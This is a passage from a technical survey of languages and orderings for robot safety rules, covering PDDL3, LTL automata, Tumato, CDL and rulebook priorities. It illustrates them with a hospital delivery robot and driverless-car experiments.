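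They considered setting priorities qualitatively but chose weights for simplicity. The metric is a weighted sum, so it does not rank preferences strictly. In one of their examples, they prefer a plan that uses every airplane over one that burns 100 units of fuel less, so they penalize an unused airplane 100 times as much as a unit of fuel. But a plan that leaves one airplane unused and saves 101 units scores better. Raising the penalty cannot prevent this, because fuel use has no upper limit.

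PDDL3 doesn't distinguish degrees of violation, so an intrusion of one centimetre counts the same as a collision. If the designer writes one preference that covers all patients, the count is 1 whether the robot crowds one patient or ten, so crowding more patients after the first adds no penalty. Writing a separate preference for each patient fixes this. When a preference is attached to an action's precondition, PDDL3 counts a violation each time the plan uses the action without satisfying the preference, so a trivial violation that happens fifty times can outweigh a serious one.

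### Linear temporal logic and the product construction

LTL lets the designer combine and nest temporal operators freely. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) builds LTL formulas from basic statements, the usual connectives ("not", "and", "or", "implies") and four temporal operators. The formula ○φ means φ holds in the next state, □φ means φ always holds, and ◇φ means φ eventually holds. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every point before that.

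The rule "never enter the ward until cleared" is therefore:

(¬ward U cleared) ∨ □¬ward

The second half is needed because U requires its right-hand side to become true at some point. Without the second half, a robot that never went near the ward would still have to get clearance.

To enforce the rule, the planner turns it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the trace one state at a time. This one has three states:

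- Waiting, where it starts. If it reads "cleared", it moves to Cleared. If it reads "ward" without "cleared", it moves to Broken. Otherwise it stays.
- Cleared, where it stays whatever it reads.
- Broken, the rejecting state, where it also stays.

An example map has four places: the pharmacy, the nurses' desk, the ward and the patient's bedside. The robot starts in the pharmacy and can drive from there to the desk or the ward. The desk's only exit leads back to the pharmacy, and the only way to the bedside is through the ward. The robot gets clearance by visiting the desk. Without the rule, the shortest plan has two moves, from the pharmacy to the ward and from the ward to the bedside.

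The planner combines the map with the automaton into a larger map called the product. Each point in it is a pair, such as (pharmacy, Waiting). A move leads from (s, p) to (t, q) if the robot can go from s to t and the automaton goes from p to q when it reads the facts that hold at t. Four places and three automaton states make 12 pairs. The planner deletes the four that contain Broken and searches the rest for the shortest path to the bedside:

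| Place | Waiting | Cleared | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | start | move 2 | deleted |
| Desk | unreachable | move 1 | deleted |
| Ward | unreachable | move 3 | deleted |
| Bedside | unreachable | move 4, goal | deleted |

The plan is to drive to the desk, return to the pharmacy, enter the ward and go on to the bedside. The robot is in the pharmacy twice and does something different each time. A planner that tracked only the robot's location could not produce this plan, because it would lack the memory that the second half of the pair provides.

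This search is sound and complete for the model because the paths to the goal through the remaining pairs are exactly the plans that obey the rule, and there are finitely many pairs. If the desk were closed, the search would end and report that no plan exists.

Deleting states is enough for rules that forbid something. A patrol robot may also have a rule such as □◇charger, which requires it to keep returning to the charger forever. For such rules the planner needs a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if reading it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The planner searches for a path to an accepting state and a loop from that state back to itself, which the robot then repeats.

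The same construction can check an existing controller. The program builds an automaton for the negation of the rule, so any accepting path is a violation. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe such a check on Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge. One rule, which had the same form as the ward rule, allowed the software to disable the vehicle only after receiving a disable command. The checking program, Spin, found that an early version of the software could fail to react to emergency commands. If a pause command arrived while the software was busy and a run command followed immediately, Alice would not stop. The team put the commands in a queue so that the software would process every one.

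### How fast the product grows

The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. If the model has |S| states and the formula has length |φ|, the product has up to O(|S|) · 2^O(|φ|) states, and searching it takes time proportional to its number of states and moves.

Suppose the hospital has ten restricted wards, each with its own clearance. The automaton has to track which clearances the robot holds, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. On a map of 100 places, this makes 102,400 pairs of place and automaton state, not counting pairs with rejecting states. Each new ward adds one line to the specification but doubles the number of pairs, so twenty wards give about 105 million.

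TCORE does not avoid these combinations, since ten facts of the seen-cleared kind also have 1,024 possible settings. But the planner that receives its output constructs only the states its search reaches, and a good search reaches few of them. Spin likewise builds the product as it searches. Explicit automata can still make the planning problem much larger. In the experiment with 416 problems, TCORE's grounded output always had fewer facts than LTL-E's, by 20.6% to 86.9%, and ten to a thousand times fewer effects. LTL-P's translation stays polynomial in size, but it solved only 19 problems, so the smaller worst case did not make planning easier.

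In return, LTL can express missions that PDDL3 can only approximate. In one of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' examples, a robot must visit cell 8, then cell 1, then three other cells in any order, and always avoid three more. The LTL formula sets this order by nesting one "eventually" inside another. In PDDL3, a sometime-before constraint would put cell 8 ahead of cell 1, but it would also forbid the robot from passing through cell 1 on its way to cell 8. A sometime-after constraint would instead make the robot return to cell 1 after every later pass through cell 8. Both approximations are safe, but either may exclude the only route.

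### Tumato and actions that go wrong

A PDDL3 plan and the path through the four-place map are fixed sequences. If the robot enters a state that the plan does not cover, it has to plan again. Tumato, a framework by Hoang Tung Dinh and colleagues, instead computes a policy, a table that gives an action for every valid state. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* extends Tumato to actions with several possible outcomes.

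Each action has one intended outcome and may have alternative ones. In the paper's factory, a mobile robot with a conveyor belt on top carries workpieces between machines and shares the floor with people. When it receives a workpiece, the intended result is that it is loaded and its conveyor is running. The workpiece may also get stuck while the conveyor runs, or block the conveyor. The planner counts only on intended outcomes to reach the goal, but it allows an action only if every listed outcome is safe:

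allowed(a, s) ⇔ every possible effect of a in s satisfies all state rules

Tumato doesn't use probabilities, because the probabilities of rare outcomes are hard to estimate. It therefore rules out any action that could break a constraint, whether that would happen once in a million attempts or half the time.

A state rule is a condition on the states that the robot may reach. In the factory, one such rule requires the conveyor to be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. The original version of Tumato had only reaction rules, which force or forbid particular actions in particular states. To get the same protection from reaction rules, the designer has to forbid receiving or delivering a workpiece in the corridor and at the charger. Driving with the conveyor on also has to be forbidden, with a separate rule for each destination that could leave the robot in either place.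 The designer has to revise the rules again whenever they add an action that can start the conveyor.

The paper claims that state rules require "an order of magnitude fewer rules". This is plausible for a factory with many destinations, but the paper doesn't give a rule count and leaves for future work a study of how well designers work with the language. Only the designer benefits, since the solver received slightly more constraints than it would have with reaction rules.

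Tumato finds the policy by translating the specification into constraint satisfaction problems, in which a solver looks for values of variables that meet every condition. The variables describe the robot's state and actions at each step, and the conditions encode the preconditions, effects, rules and goals. For each state rule, Tumato adds a condition on every state that could come next. It solves one problem for each valid starting state and records the solution's first step in the table.

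The solver can also choose several actions to run at once, but then it has to allow for any of them taking effect first. For example, when a robot is at the second workstation with no load and its conveyor running, Tumato's factory policy has it only stop the conveyor. If the robot also drove away at the same time, it might reach the corridor before the belt stopped.

The factory model has 32 states and 8 actions. Tumato took 2 to 3 seconds to compute the policy on a 1.6 GHz laptop-class processor. During that time, the solver added constraints to rule out conflicting plans, increasing the total from 518 to 5,266. A larger model with 18 actions and 2,688 states, 84 times as many, took about 75 seconds, or roughly 25 to 38 times as long.

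State rules refer only to the current state, so to express "never enter the ward until cleared", the designer has to add a variable that records the clearance. In LTL, the automaton keeps this record automatically. Each added variable doubles the number of states. Ten would turn 2,688 states into about 2.75 million, and if solving time grew in proportion, 75 seconds would become about 21 hours.

According to the paper, the solver finds a sound and complete policy whenever one exists. A complete policy covers every valid state, which is a stricter requirement than finding a plan from one starting point. A single state with no safe action makes the whole specification fail. In the paper's 25-cell grid, where the outer cells are unsafe and the robot may drift sideways, the designer has to declare many cells impossible before Tumato returns any policy. When Tumato fails, it reports the state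 that caused the failure, so the designer learns of the gap before the robot runs.

The safety guarantee covers only the outcomes that the designer listed. If a person pushes the robot into an unsafe state, the policy guarantees a safe next state only if one step can restore safety. The robot makes progress towards the goal only if the intended outcome eventually happens. A robot that lacks the power to climb a ramp would try the same action forever.

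### Mixing instructions and conditions in CDL

The robot also has to choose grasps, positions and paths from infinitely many possibilities, and its programmers often know a good way of doing part of the job. Mao, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Hybrid Declarative-Imperative Representations for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Decision-Making*, designed a language for this, CDL, and a planner for it called Crow. A CDL program consists of behaviours, each with a goal and a body. A behaviour for the hospital might look like this:

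```
behavior enter_ward(w: Ward):
  goal: inside(w)
  body:
    achieve cleared(w)
    assert doorway_free(w)
    do drive_into(w)
  eff:
    inside[w] = true
```

The do line directly runs one of the robot's controllers. The achieve line states a condition, and Crow finds one of possibly several behaviours that bring it about. The assert line requires a condition to be true at that point in the plan. The eff section describes what the behaviour changes, and Crow uses it to predict the state at each later step. The bind statement is used to find a value that meets a condition, such as a path connecting two points.

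Crow starts from the goal and replaces achieve statements with the bodies of behaviours until only controller calls, checks and effects remain. It discards any candidate with a failed assertion. A programmer can widen the search by marking a group of subgoals as promotable, which lets Crow achieve them in any order and interleave their steps. The programmer can also narrow the search with a commit statement, which makes Crow keep the first solution it finds for part of the problem.

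Mao and colleagues tested three programs on a robot that has to move obstacles out of its way. The simplest picks a path to the goal and clears everything on it. The second goes through an intermediate point and clears each stretch before driving it. The most general uses the same intermediate points but allows any order, so the robot can clear the far end of the route first. They ran each program ten times on an easy, a medium and a hard problem. Only the most general program can solve the hard one, in which the robot must pull one obstacle aside first to make room for the others. The more general programs also solved the easy problem, but they took longer because they had more options to try. To change the strategy, the researchers rewrote a few lines of CDL and left Crow unchanged. The results show a tradeoff between speed and generality, but three small problems are weak evidence for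 a language meant for household robots.

If Crow never tracks more than K unfinished subgoals at once, the time to find a plan is at most N^O(K), where N is the number of objects. If the exponent is simply K, the bound for 20 objects is 400 when K = 2 and 160,000 when K = 4. Programmers can keep K small by committing to subgoals that don't affect each other. If they misjudge which subgoals are independent, Crow may fail to find a plan that exists. For example, it may commit to putting the first obstacle in the only space where the second would fit.

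Mao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A plan is internally sound if every assertion is true in the states that Crow predicts, and externally sound if it achieves the goal in the world. They prove that an internally sound plan is also externally sound if it ends with a check of the goal and the declared effects match what really happens. This guarantee doesn't cover programs without checks. If a programmer writes only direct instructions, Crow carries them out in order, and the programmer is responsible for getting them right.

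They also prove that Crow always terminates with a sound plan if the program can generate one at a finite depth. If there is no such plan, Crow may never stop, because it keeps searching deeper until it finds one. The implementation also limits how many samples Crow draws when choosing each continuous value, so it can miss a solution that the theorem covers, such as a narrow path between two beds.

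CDL's main weakness for safety rules is that an assertion applies only at the point where it appears. To keep the robot out of the ward throughout, the designer has to add a check after every behaviour that moves the robot. If a programmer adds a new movement behaviour and forgets the check, the rule doesn't cover that behaviour. Tumato's reaction rules have a similar problem.

CDL also has no "while" loops, so a programmer cannot write "keep moving until clear of the bed". CDL does allow a loop of five steps, because Crow can compute the sequence of commands without the bed's location.

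### Choosing a language

*Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Vermaelen, 2023) compares three of these approaches. Vermaelen considers computing time the main drawback of LTL. He objects to PDDL because the robot has to plan again when something unexpected happens, and the new search may fail while the robot is at work. Vermaelen develops Tumato and has not yet measured it against the others, but his objection to replanning is serious for a robot that cannot safely stand still.

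PDDL3 is the natural first choice for the hospital robot because the robot's rules mostly take the form "always" or "not before", the building has many objects, and ordinary planners can solve the compiled problems. The designer should check that the chosen planner accepts constraints, since Planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, rates support for them as medium and their use as low. PDDL3's operators are also precise enough to check plans from other sources, and *LexiCon* (2025) uses five of them to verify plans that language models write.

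LTL is worth the trouble when the order of events is complicated or the mission never ends. Tumato suits a robot with a few thousand states at most whose actions often go wrong, especially among people, because it has a response ready for every state. CDL is better when the hard part is finding grasps and paths and the programmers know which parts of the task they can solve separately. A designer can also combine them, for instance by using PDDL3 to plan the route and CDL to open the doors, but must then define doors the same way in both models.

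None of the four languages can express that a deep intrusion into a patient's space is worse than a shallow one. That requires a language with graded violations, such as signal temporal logic. The four also treat all hard constraints as equally important. Tumato ranks goals in the order the designer lists them, so a low battery comes before a delivery, but its developers leave the weighting of safety rules to future work. A planner using any of these languages therefore has no plan to return when only P1 and P2 are left.

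## Ranking the rules

A priority between r1 and r2 determines what the hospital robot should do when its only options are to crowd a patient (P1) or cross the restricted ward (P2). A designer may also want to leave some priorities open, perhaps because nobody at the hospital has decided whether crowding is worse than trespassing. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues allows both.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a finite set of rules together with a preorder on them. Each rule has a violation score. The preorder is the relation "ranks at least as high as". Every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if r1 ranks at least as high as r2, and r2 at least as high as r3, then r1 ranks at least as high as r3. A rule outranks another if it ranks at least as high and the reverse is false. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking in either direction.

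The ranking of rules determines a ranking of plans. Let r(x) be the score of plan x on rule r. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ that outranks r has r′(x) < r′(y)

Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. Plan x is strictly better than y if it is at least as good as y and the reverse is not true. A plan is optimal if no available plan is strictly better.

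Suppose r1 outranks r2, r2 outranks r3 and r3 outranks r4. P2 does worse than P1 on r2, by 20 seconds, but better on r1, which outranks r2, so P2 is at least as good as P1. P1 is not at least as good as P2, because it does worse on r1 and no rule outranks r1. Running the same test on every pair puts the plans in the order P3, P4, P2, P1, from best to worst. Lexicographic choice gives the same order, and Censi and colleagues point out that it always does when the rules form a single line.

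Suppose the designer leaves r1 and r2 unranked against each other but keeps both above r3, and r3 above r4. P3 still beats P1 and P2, because it does better than P1 on r1 and better than P2 on r2, and both rules outrank the two that P3 breaks. P4 also beats P1 and P2, and P3 still beats P4. Only the comparison between P1 and P2 changes. P1 does worse than P2 on r1 but better on r2, and no rule outranks r1 or r2, so neither plan is at least as good as the other. If P3 and P4 are unavailable, P1 and P2 are both optimal and the robot may carry out either.

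Under a rulebook, two plans tie only if they have the same score on every rule, so incomparable plans are not tied. For example, P2 is strictly better than a slower version of itself that spends 25 seconds in the ward, but P1 is incomparable to both. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", P1 would be exactly as good as both plans, even though P2 is better than the slower one.

Censi and colleagues prove that the ranking of plans is itself a preorder, so the robot can never prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Suppose plan x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule. Then at least one of the two steps, from z to y or from y to x, worsened the score on that rule, and the same step must have improved the score on a higher rule. If the other step undid this improvement, it must have improved the score on a still higher rule. The rulebook is finite,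 so this sequence of higher rules must end at one on which x does better than z.

An investigator can also infer from the definition that any plan that does better than an optimal plan on one rule must do worse on another rule that is not lower in priority. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* establishes this property for its extension of rulebooks. When a patient's family asks why the robot took P1 and crowded the patient, the hospital can answer that the only alternative was to enter the ward, and that its rules do not rank crowding above trespassing. The family may still think the rules are wrong, and can then challenge them directly.

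### Equal rank and incomparability

Two rules can also have equal rank, meaning each ranks at least as high as the other. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks*, staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank, while the safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable.

If a rulebook has only two rules, plans are ranked the same way whether the rules are equal or incomparable. A plan can make up for doing worse on one rule only by doing better on a strictly higher one, and here neither rule is higher. So plan x is at least as good as plan y only if x does no worse on either rule. This is Pareto dominance, the usual way to compare plans when nobody has said which objective matters more. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes rulebooks as covering Pareto dominance, lexicographic order,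 and mixtures of the two.

The difference appears when there are other rules. Suppose the designer ranks r1 above r3 and r3 above r4, but leaves r2 unranked. P2 and P3 are then incomparable, because P2 does worse on r2, P3 does worse on r3, and no higher rule separates them. If the designer now gives r1 and r2 equal rank, r2 takes on all of r1's relations to other rules. It therefore outranks r3, which makes P3 strictly better than P2.

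A designer can later rank either rule in an incomparable pair above the other, or make the two equal. Equal rank is already a decision, and changing it to a strict ranking would contradict the rulebook. A designer who has not considered how two rules compare should therefore leave them incomparable.

Rules can also end up with equal rank by accident. If one engineer ranks r1 at least as high as r2, another ranks r2 at least as high as r3, and a third ranks r3 at least as high as r1, transitivity makes all three rules equal in rank, although each engineer may have meant a strict priority.

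### Does a weighted sum give all rules equal rank?

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks* claims that weighted approaches correspond to rules of equal importance, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* repeats this. The claim is not quite right under the definition they both use. Suppose r3 and r4 have equal rank, below r1 and r2. Plan P3 delivers six minutes late and leaves a door open, while P4 never delivers. P3 does better on r3 and worse on r4, and neither rule outranks the other, so the plans are incomparable. The robot may therefore choose P4, leaving the patient without medicine to avoid leaving a door open. Under the weighted sum, P3 is better, with a score of 61 against 600 for P4.

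To get the weighted sum, the designer also has to merge the two rules into one, for instance with the score 10 × r3 + r4. The designer must choose the weights 10 and 1, because equal rank does not determine how many open doors are as bad as a minute's delay.

Equal rank also allows plans that no weights would select. Suppose three plans fully satisfy r1 and r2. The first is 10 minutes late and leaves no doors open, the second is on time and leaves 10 doors open, and the third is 6 minutes late and leaves 6 doors open. If r3 and r4 have equal rank, all three plans are optimal. Now suppose a weighted sum is used instead, with positive weights a for each minute late and b for each open door, where lower scores are better. The third plan scores 6a + 6b. The first two score 10a and 10b, which average 5a + 5b, so at least one of them always scores lower than the third. A weighted sum matches a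 rulebook only after the designer has combined the equal rules into a single rule.

In one of Censi and colleagues' driving experiments, a car has to change lanes before a junction, but a stationary vehicle is in the way. One rule penalises changing lanes too close to the junction, and another penalises turning away from the lane's direction. The researchers rank the two rules equally and add their scores, after multiplying the turning score by a constant. Changing the constant changes the car's path, although the ranking stays the same.

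### Extending a rulebook

A designer rarely writes all the rules and priorities at once. Censi and colleagues define three operations for extending a rulebook without reversing any strict preference that it already expresses:

| Operation | What the designer does | Strict preferences between plans | Ties between plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority refinement | Ranks rules that had no ranking | Kept | Kept |
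| Aggregation | Merges rules of equal rank into one | Kept | Kept |
| Augmentation | Adds a rule below all the others | Kept | Can break |

Their example of priority refinement has a car passing a stationary vehicle. Getting past has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of obstacles come in between, unranked against each other. The car can choose among four paths:

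- a stops behind the vehicle.
- b passes close to it without leaving the lane.
- c crosses the lane boundary and keeps clear.
- d does the same as c but is longer.

The rulebook ranks path a worst and c above d, but leaves b incomparable to both c and d. From best to worst, the order becomes b, c, d, a if the designer puts lane keeping above clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance comes first. Both orders preserve the original rulebook's comparisons and add only the missing ones. The researchers ran their planner for nuTonomy's test car, a Renault Zoe, with each ranking. As expected, the car squeezed past when lane keeping came first and crossed the boundary when clearance did.

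For aggregation, the merged score must rise whenever one of the original scores rises and the other stays the same. A sum with positive weights meets this condition. So does a sum of squares, under which the best plan would be the one that is 6 minutes late with 6 doors open (36 + 36 = 72, against 100 for each of the others). Taking the larger of the two scores does not meet the condition, because a plan with scores of 3 and 1 is strictly better than one with scores of 3 and 2, but both get a merged score of 3.

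The rule added by augmentation can break ties between plans that had identical scores. If two corridors are equally good under the four hospital rules, a fifth rule against noise at night can make one preferable.

Adding a rule anywhere else risks changing existing preferences. Suppose the designer inserts "keep out of the kitchen" between r2 and r3, and the long way round goes through the kitchen. P4 now beats P3, reversing their earlier order, and the robot stays where it is. If the designer instead puts the kitchen rule below r2 but leaves it unranked against r3, P3 and P4 become incomparable. Censi and colleagues show that adding a rule can erase an existing preference even when, as here, the new rule isn't ranked above any other.

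The three operations preserve the rulebook's existing preferences, including mistaken ones. This matters for repairs, such as adding the missing rule against leaving medicine unattended outside a patient's door. If the designer ranks that rule last, it will only decide between plans with identical scores on r1 to r4, which is hardly enough for a dangerous drug. If it is ranked higher, it can overturn existing preferences, and the designer has to check the whole rulebook again.

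### Law at the top, manufacturers below

Censi and colleagues propose using these operations to divide the work between regulators and manufacturers. They think engineers should not choose the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. National or global regulation would set those after an informed public discussion, and manufacturers would settle the rest. Several countries could also share a base set of rules, with each adding its own. Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician who works on rulebooks, described a simple case to Iowa State University. In it, the law puts avoiding harm to people and property first but does not rank staying in lane against staying away from the kerb. Manufacturers may put those two rules in either order, as long as both stay below avoiding harm.

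One experiment shows why the choice of ranking might belong to the public. The researchers made the planner register two vehicles as having suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it was bound to hit one of them. The score was the car's expected speed at impact. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, since swerving gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by a third party, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. This ranking kept the car from being at fault but led to a faster impact. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in such a ranking, but the people in the other vehicle may object to it.

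A manufacturer can refine, aggregate and augment the legal rulebook, but these operations preserve every strict preference in it. A regulator could therefore fault a car's choice without knowing the manufacturer's changes, by showing that another available plan was strictly better under the legal rulebook.

But the law would have to specify the scores as well as the ranking. "Avoid collisions first" can mean minimising the speed at impact or minimising the energy transferred to human bodies, and a manufacturer free to choose between them could change which plan is best. The law would also have to be fairly complete, because a manufacturer that discovers a new hazard can add a rule only below the legal ones. It should add that rule before its comfort rules, because augmentation would otherwise rank it below them.

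A lot could be left to manufacturers. nuTonomy's production code in 2019 had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. These would fall into about a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of the groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. With twelve groups, the other eleven could be ordered in 11!, or almost 40 million, ways. Two cars could obey the same law and behave quite differently at the same junction, and other drivers might find them hard to predict.

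### Refining to a total order

Most planners that work with ranked rules need a total order, in which every rule ranks above or below every other. A designer can turn any rulebook into a total order by merging each group of equal rules into a single rule, then repeatedly picking a rule that no remaining rule outranks and placing it next in the order. If several rules qualify, the designer chooses which goes next.

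A plan that is optimal under the total order is also optimal under the original rulebook, because the refinement preserves strict preferences: any plan strictly better under the original would also be strictly better under the total order. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* relies on this result to assume a total order "without loss of generality".

The assumption is harmless if any optimal plan will do, but a designer who ranks two incomparable rules only because the planner needs an order gives up every optimal plan that compromises between them. Suppose P3 and P4 are unavailable and the planner finds a fifth plan, P5, in which the robot cuts across a corner of the ward for 5 seconds and passes 5 cm inside a patient's clearance. With r1 and r2 incomparable, P1, P2 and P5 are all optimal. If the designer puts r1 first, the planner returns P2, which never intrudes on anyone. If r2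 comes first, it returns P1, which never enters the ward. Neither order can produce P5, though many people would think it the most sensible of the three. To get P5, the designer has to give r1 and r2 equal rank and merge them. With the original weights of 100 and 2, P5 then has the lowest score, 15, compared with 20 for P1 and 40 for P2.

A planner could instead return all the optimal plans and let a person choose. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that finding all of them, rather than just one, is useful for working out after an accident whether a robot followed its priorities. But Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues note that the number of optimal plans can grow exponentially with the size of the map. A moving car also can't wait for a person to choose. It seems best to keep the partial order as the official specification and give the robot a total order derived from it.

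### Classes of equal rules

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* uses a structure called TORQ, in which any two rules are either equal in rank or one ranks above the other. No rules are incomparable, so they fall into classes ordered by importance. The controller needs this order because it drops rules one class at a time, starting with the least important.

To compare two trajectories, the method finds the highest-priority class in which each one breaks a rule. The trajectory whose class has lower priority is better. If the class is the same for both, the trajectory with the smaller maximum violation score in that class is better. In the paper's example, clearance from parked vehicles comes first, lane keeping and the speed limit share the next class, and comfort comes last. Trajectory a breaks the clearance rule, so it is worse than b and c, which break only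 lower-priority rules. In the class for lane keeping and the speed limit, the maximum violation score is 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, so b is best.

Taking the largest score spares the designer from choosing weights, but it treats 0.4 on lane keeping as equal to 0.4 on speeding, so the trade-off still depends on how the designer scaled each rule to run from 0 to 1. It also fails the condition for aggregation. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.4 on lane keeping and 0.1 on speeding, and another scores 0.4 and 0.3. The maxima are equal, so on the most natural reading of the definition, comfort decides, and the car may speed more to ride more smoothly. Under a rulebook with the same classes, the first trajectory is strictly better however uncomfortable it is. Such ties occur whenever both trajectories share the same worst violation, for example if every way past a parked truck takes the car equally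 far out of its lane, though the paper sets ties aside on the grounds that continuous scores rarely coincide.

The paper assigns 1 to the lowest class, but the example assigns 1 to clearance, which the paper treats as the highest. A program that used these numbers as written would give up clearance before comfort.

### Ranking goals

A designer can also rank what the robot should achieve. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) does this with a partial order on goals written in a version of LTL for finite traces. It lets goals be incomparable because people sometimes have to decide before they have enough information or time, and because some values, such as avoiding harm to one person and rescuing several others, may have no common measure.

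One example is a robot bee with a limited battery that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other flower. The worst outcome is pollinating only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with tulips both fall in between, and the owner does not rank them against each other.

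The method compares two traces using only their best goals, which are the goals a trace achieves without also achieving a preferable one. One trace is at least as good as another if each of its best goals is at least as good as some best goal of the other. If visiting A is preferable to visiting B, a trace that visits both is exactly as good as one that visits only A.

This makes the method a poor substitute for a rulebook for safety rules. Suppose a designer states "stay clear of people" and "stay out of the ward" as goals and prefers the first. P2 achieves only the first and P3 achieves both, but they have the same best goal, so the robot may cross the ward needlessly. The designer can add a third goal, "do both", and prefer it to the other two, but the number of such combinations grows exponentially with the number of rules.

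When two goals are incomparable, the definition can rank a trace that meets only one of them strictly above a trace that meets both. Suppose the goals are "deliver to Ann" and "deliver to Ben", with no preference between them. A trace that serves only Ann has one best goal, which matches a best goal of the trace that serves both patients. The reverse fails because "deliver to Ben", also a best goal of the second trace, is not at least as good as "deliver to Ann". The bee example avoids this problem because its four outcomes exclude one another. Designers who use the method should write their goals the same way or add the combined goal at the top.

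Rahmani and colleagues also handle goals of equal standing differently, replacing two such goals with a single goal that the robot meets by achieving either one. That suits alternatives, such as two acceptable charging stations, but not two safety rules of equal rank, because both still matter.

### When weights reproduce a ranking

Weights can reproduce a total order exactly if the scores are discrete and bounded. For example, three rules with violation levels from 0 to 7 can be given weights of 64, 8 and 1. The worst violation of the lower two rules, (0, 7, 7), then scores 56 + 7 = 63, while the smallest violation of the top rule, (1, 0, 0), scores 64. The three levels act as the digits of a base-8 number, so the weighted sum ranks all 512 combinations in lexicographic order.

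In general, let wᵢ be the weight of rule i, δᵢ the smallest amount by which two different scores on it can differ, and Mᵢ its maximum score. Weights reproduce the ranking if, for every rule i:

wᵢ × δᵢ > the sum of wⱼ × Mⱼ over all rules j below i

Every rule except the lowest needs a smallest step, and every rule except the highest needs a maximum. In the hospital example, suppose r1 counts whole centimetres, r2 whole seconds up to 600, r3 whole minutes up to 60 and r4 doors up to 10. The smallest whole-number weights, from r4 up to r1, are then 1, 11, 671 and 403,271. P3 scores 67, P4 660, P2 13,420 and P1 8,065,420, which matches their order under the ranking.

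The weights grow quickly as the designer adds rules. Standard double-precision arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. At eight levels per rule, that is enough for at most 17 rules. It would cover nuTonomy's 15 rules, but the designer would have to merge a set of 200 into groups first. Coarse levels also make the robot ignore any difference smaller than a step, even on the top rule.

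If violations of a higher rule can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no fixed weights work, because a saving in time will outweigh a small enough intrusion. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) proves that as each rule's weight shrinks towards zero relative to the weight of the rule above it, the weighted sum eventually orders any given pair of plans correctly. How far the weights must shrink depends on the pair, and in general no single setting works for all pairs.

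A more complicated formula can sometimes reproduce a ranking that weights cannot. If r1 is measured in whole centimetres and lateness, r3, has no upper limit, the score r1 + r3 / (1 + r3) ranks outcomes correctly, because the fraction rises with lateness but never reaches 1. When both scores are continuous, no formula can reproduce the ranking, as the earlier proof about distances and fractions shows. The economist Gerard Debreu published this result in 1954. Weights from number systems with infinitesimals can represent the order, but Penlington and colleagues report that heavy computation and numerical instability have limited their use.

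No choice of weights can represent a partial order. Weights give each plan a single number, so any two plans are either ranked or tied. P1 is incomparable both to P2 and to the slower trip through the ward, but scoring it as tied with both would also tie P2 with the slower trip, which P2 beats. At best, weights can reproduce one of the total orders that refine the rulebook.

Even where suitable weights exist, very large ones can make a planner unreliable. Many planners improve a trajectory by following the slope of its total score. Penlington and colleagues warn that when the top rule's slope is much larger than all the others, these planners become numerically unstable and may stop exploring routes that would better satisfy the lower rules.

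## Finding conflicts and gaps before the robot runs

A planner with ranked rules returns its best plan even when the rules are faulty, so the designer has to look for faults before the robot runs. Programs can do much of the checking in this table, but a person has to decide on most of the remedies.

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Priority cycle | A chain of "ranks above" leads from a rule back to itself | Whoever set one of the priorities withdraws it |
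| Contradiction | No plan keeps all the rules, whatever happens around the robot | Reword or delete one of the rules involved |
| Conflict in some situations | Some behaviour of people or objects makes a violation unavoidable | Make sure the ranking settles it, or state an assumption |
| Assumption the robot can defeat | A valid controller can get stuck where the goal is out of reach | Rewrite the assumption so that the robot cannot make it false |
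| Idleness | The robot keeps every rule by doing nothing, or with an action disabled | Add a rule that requires the action |
| Missing rule | A plan that the staff reject gets a perfect score | Add the rule and choose its rank |
| Undefined term | Two people score the same plan differently | Agree on examples, then write the score |
| Doubtful score | Two plausible scores select different plans under one ranking | Choose the score by its effects on test cases |
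| Unranked pair | Several optimal plans break different rules | Rank the pair, or record that either plan will do |

### Priority cycles

Suppose legislators rank r1 (clearance around people) above r2 (the restricted ward), the robot's manufacturer ranks r2 above r3 (punctuality), and the city council ranks r3 above r1. A rulebook stores each priority as "ranks at least as high as", so transitivity makes all three rules equal in rank. The program reports no error, because three equally ranked rules form a valid preorder.

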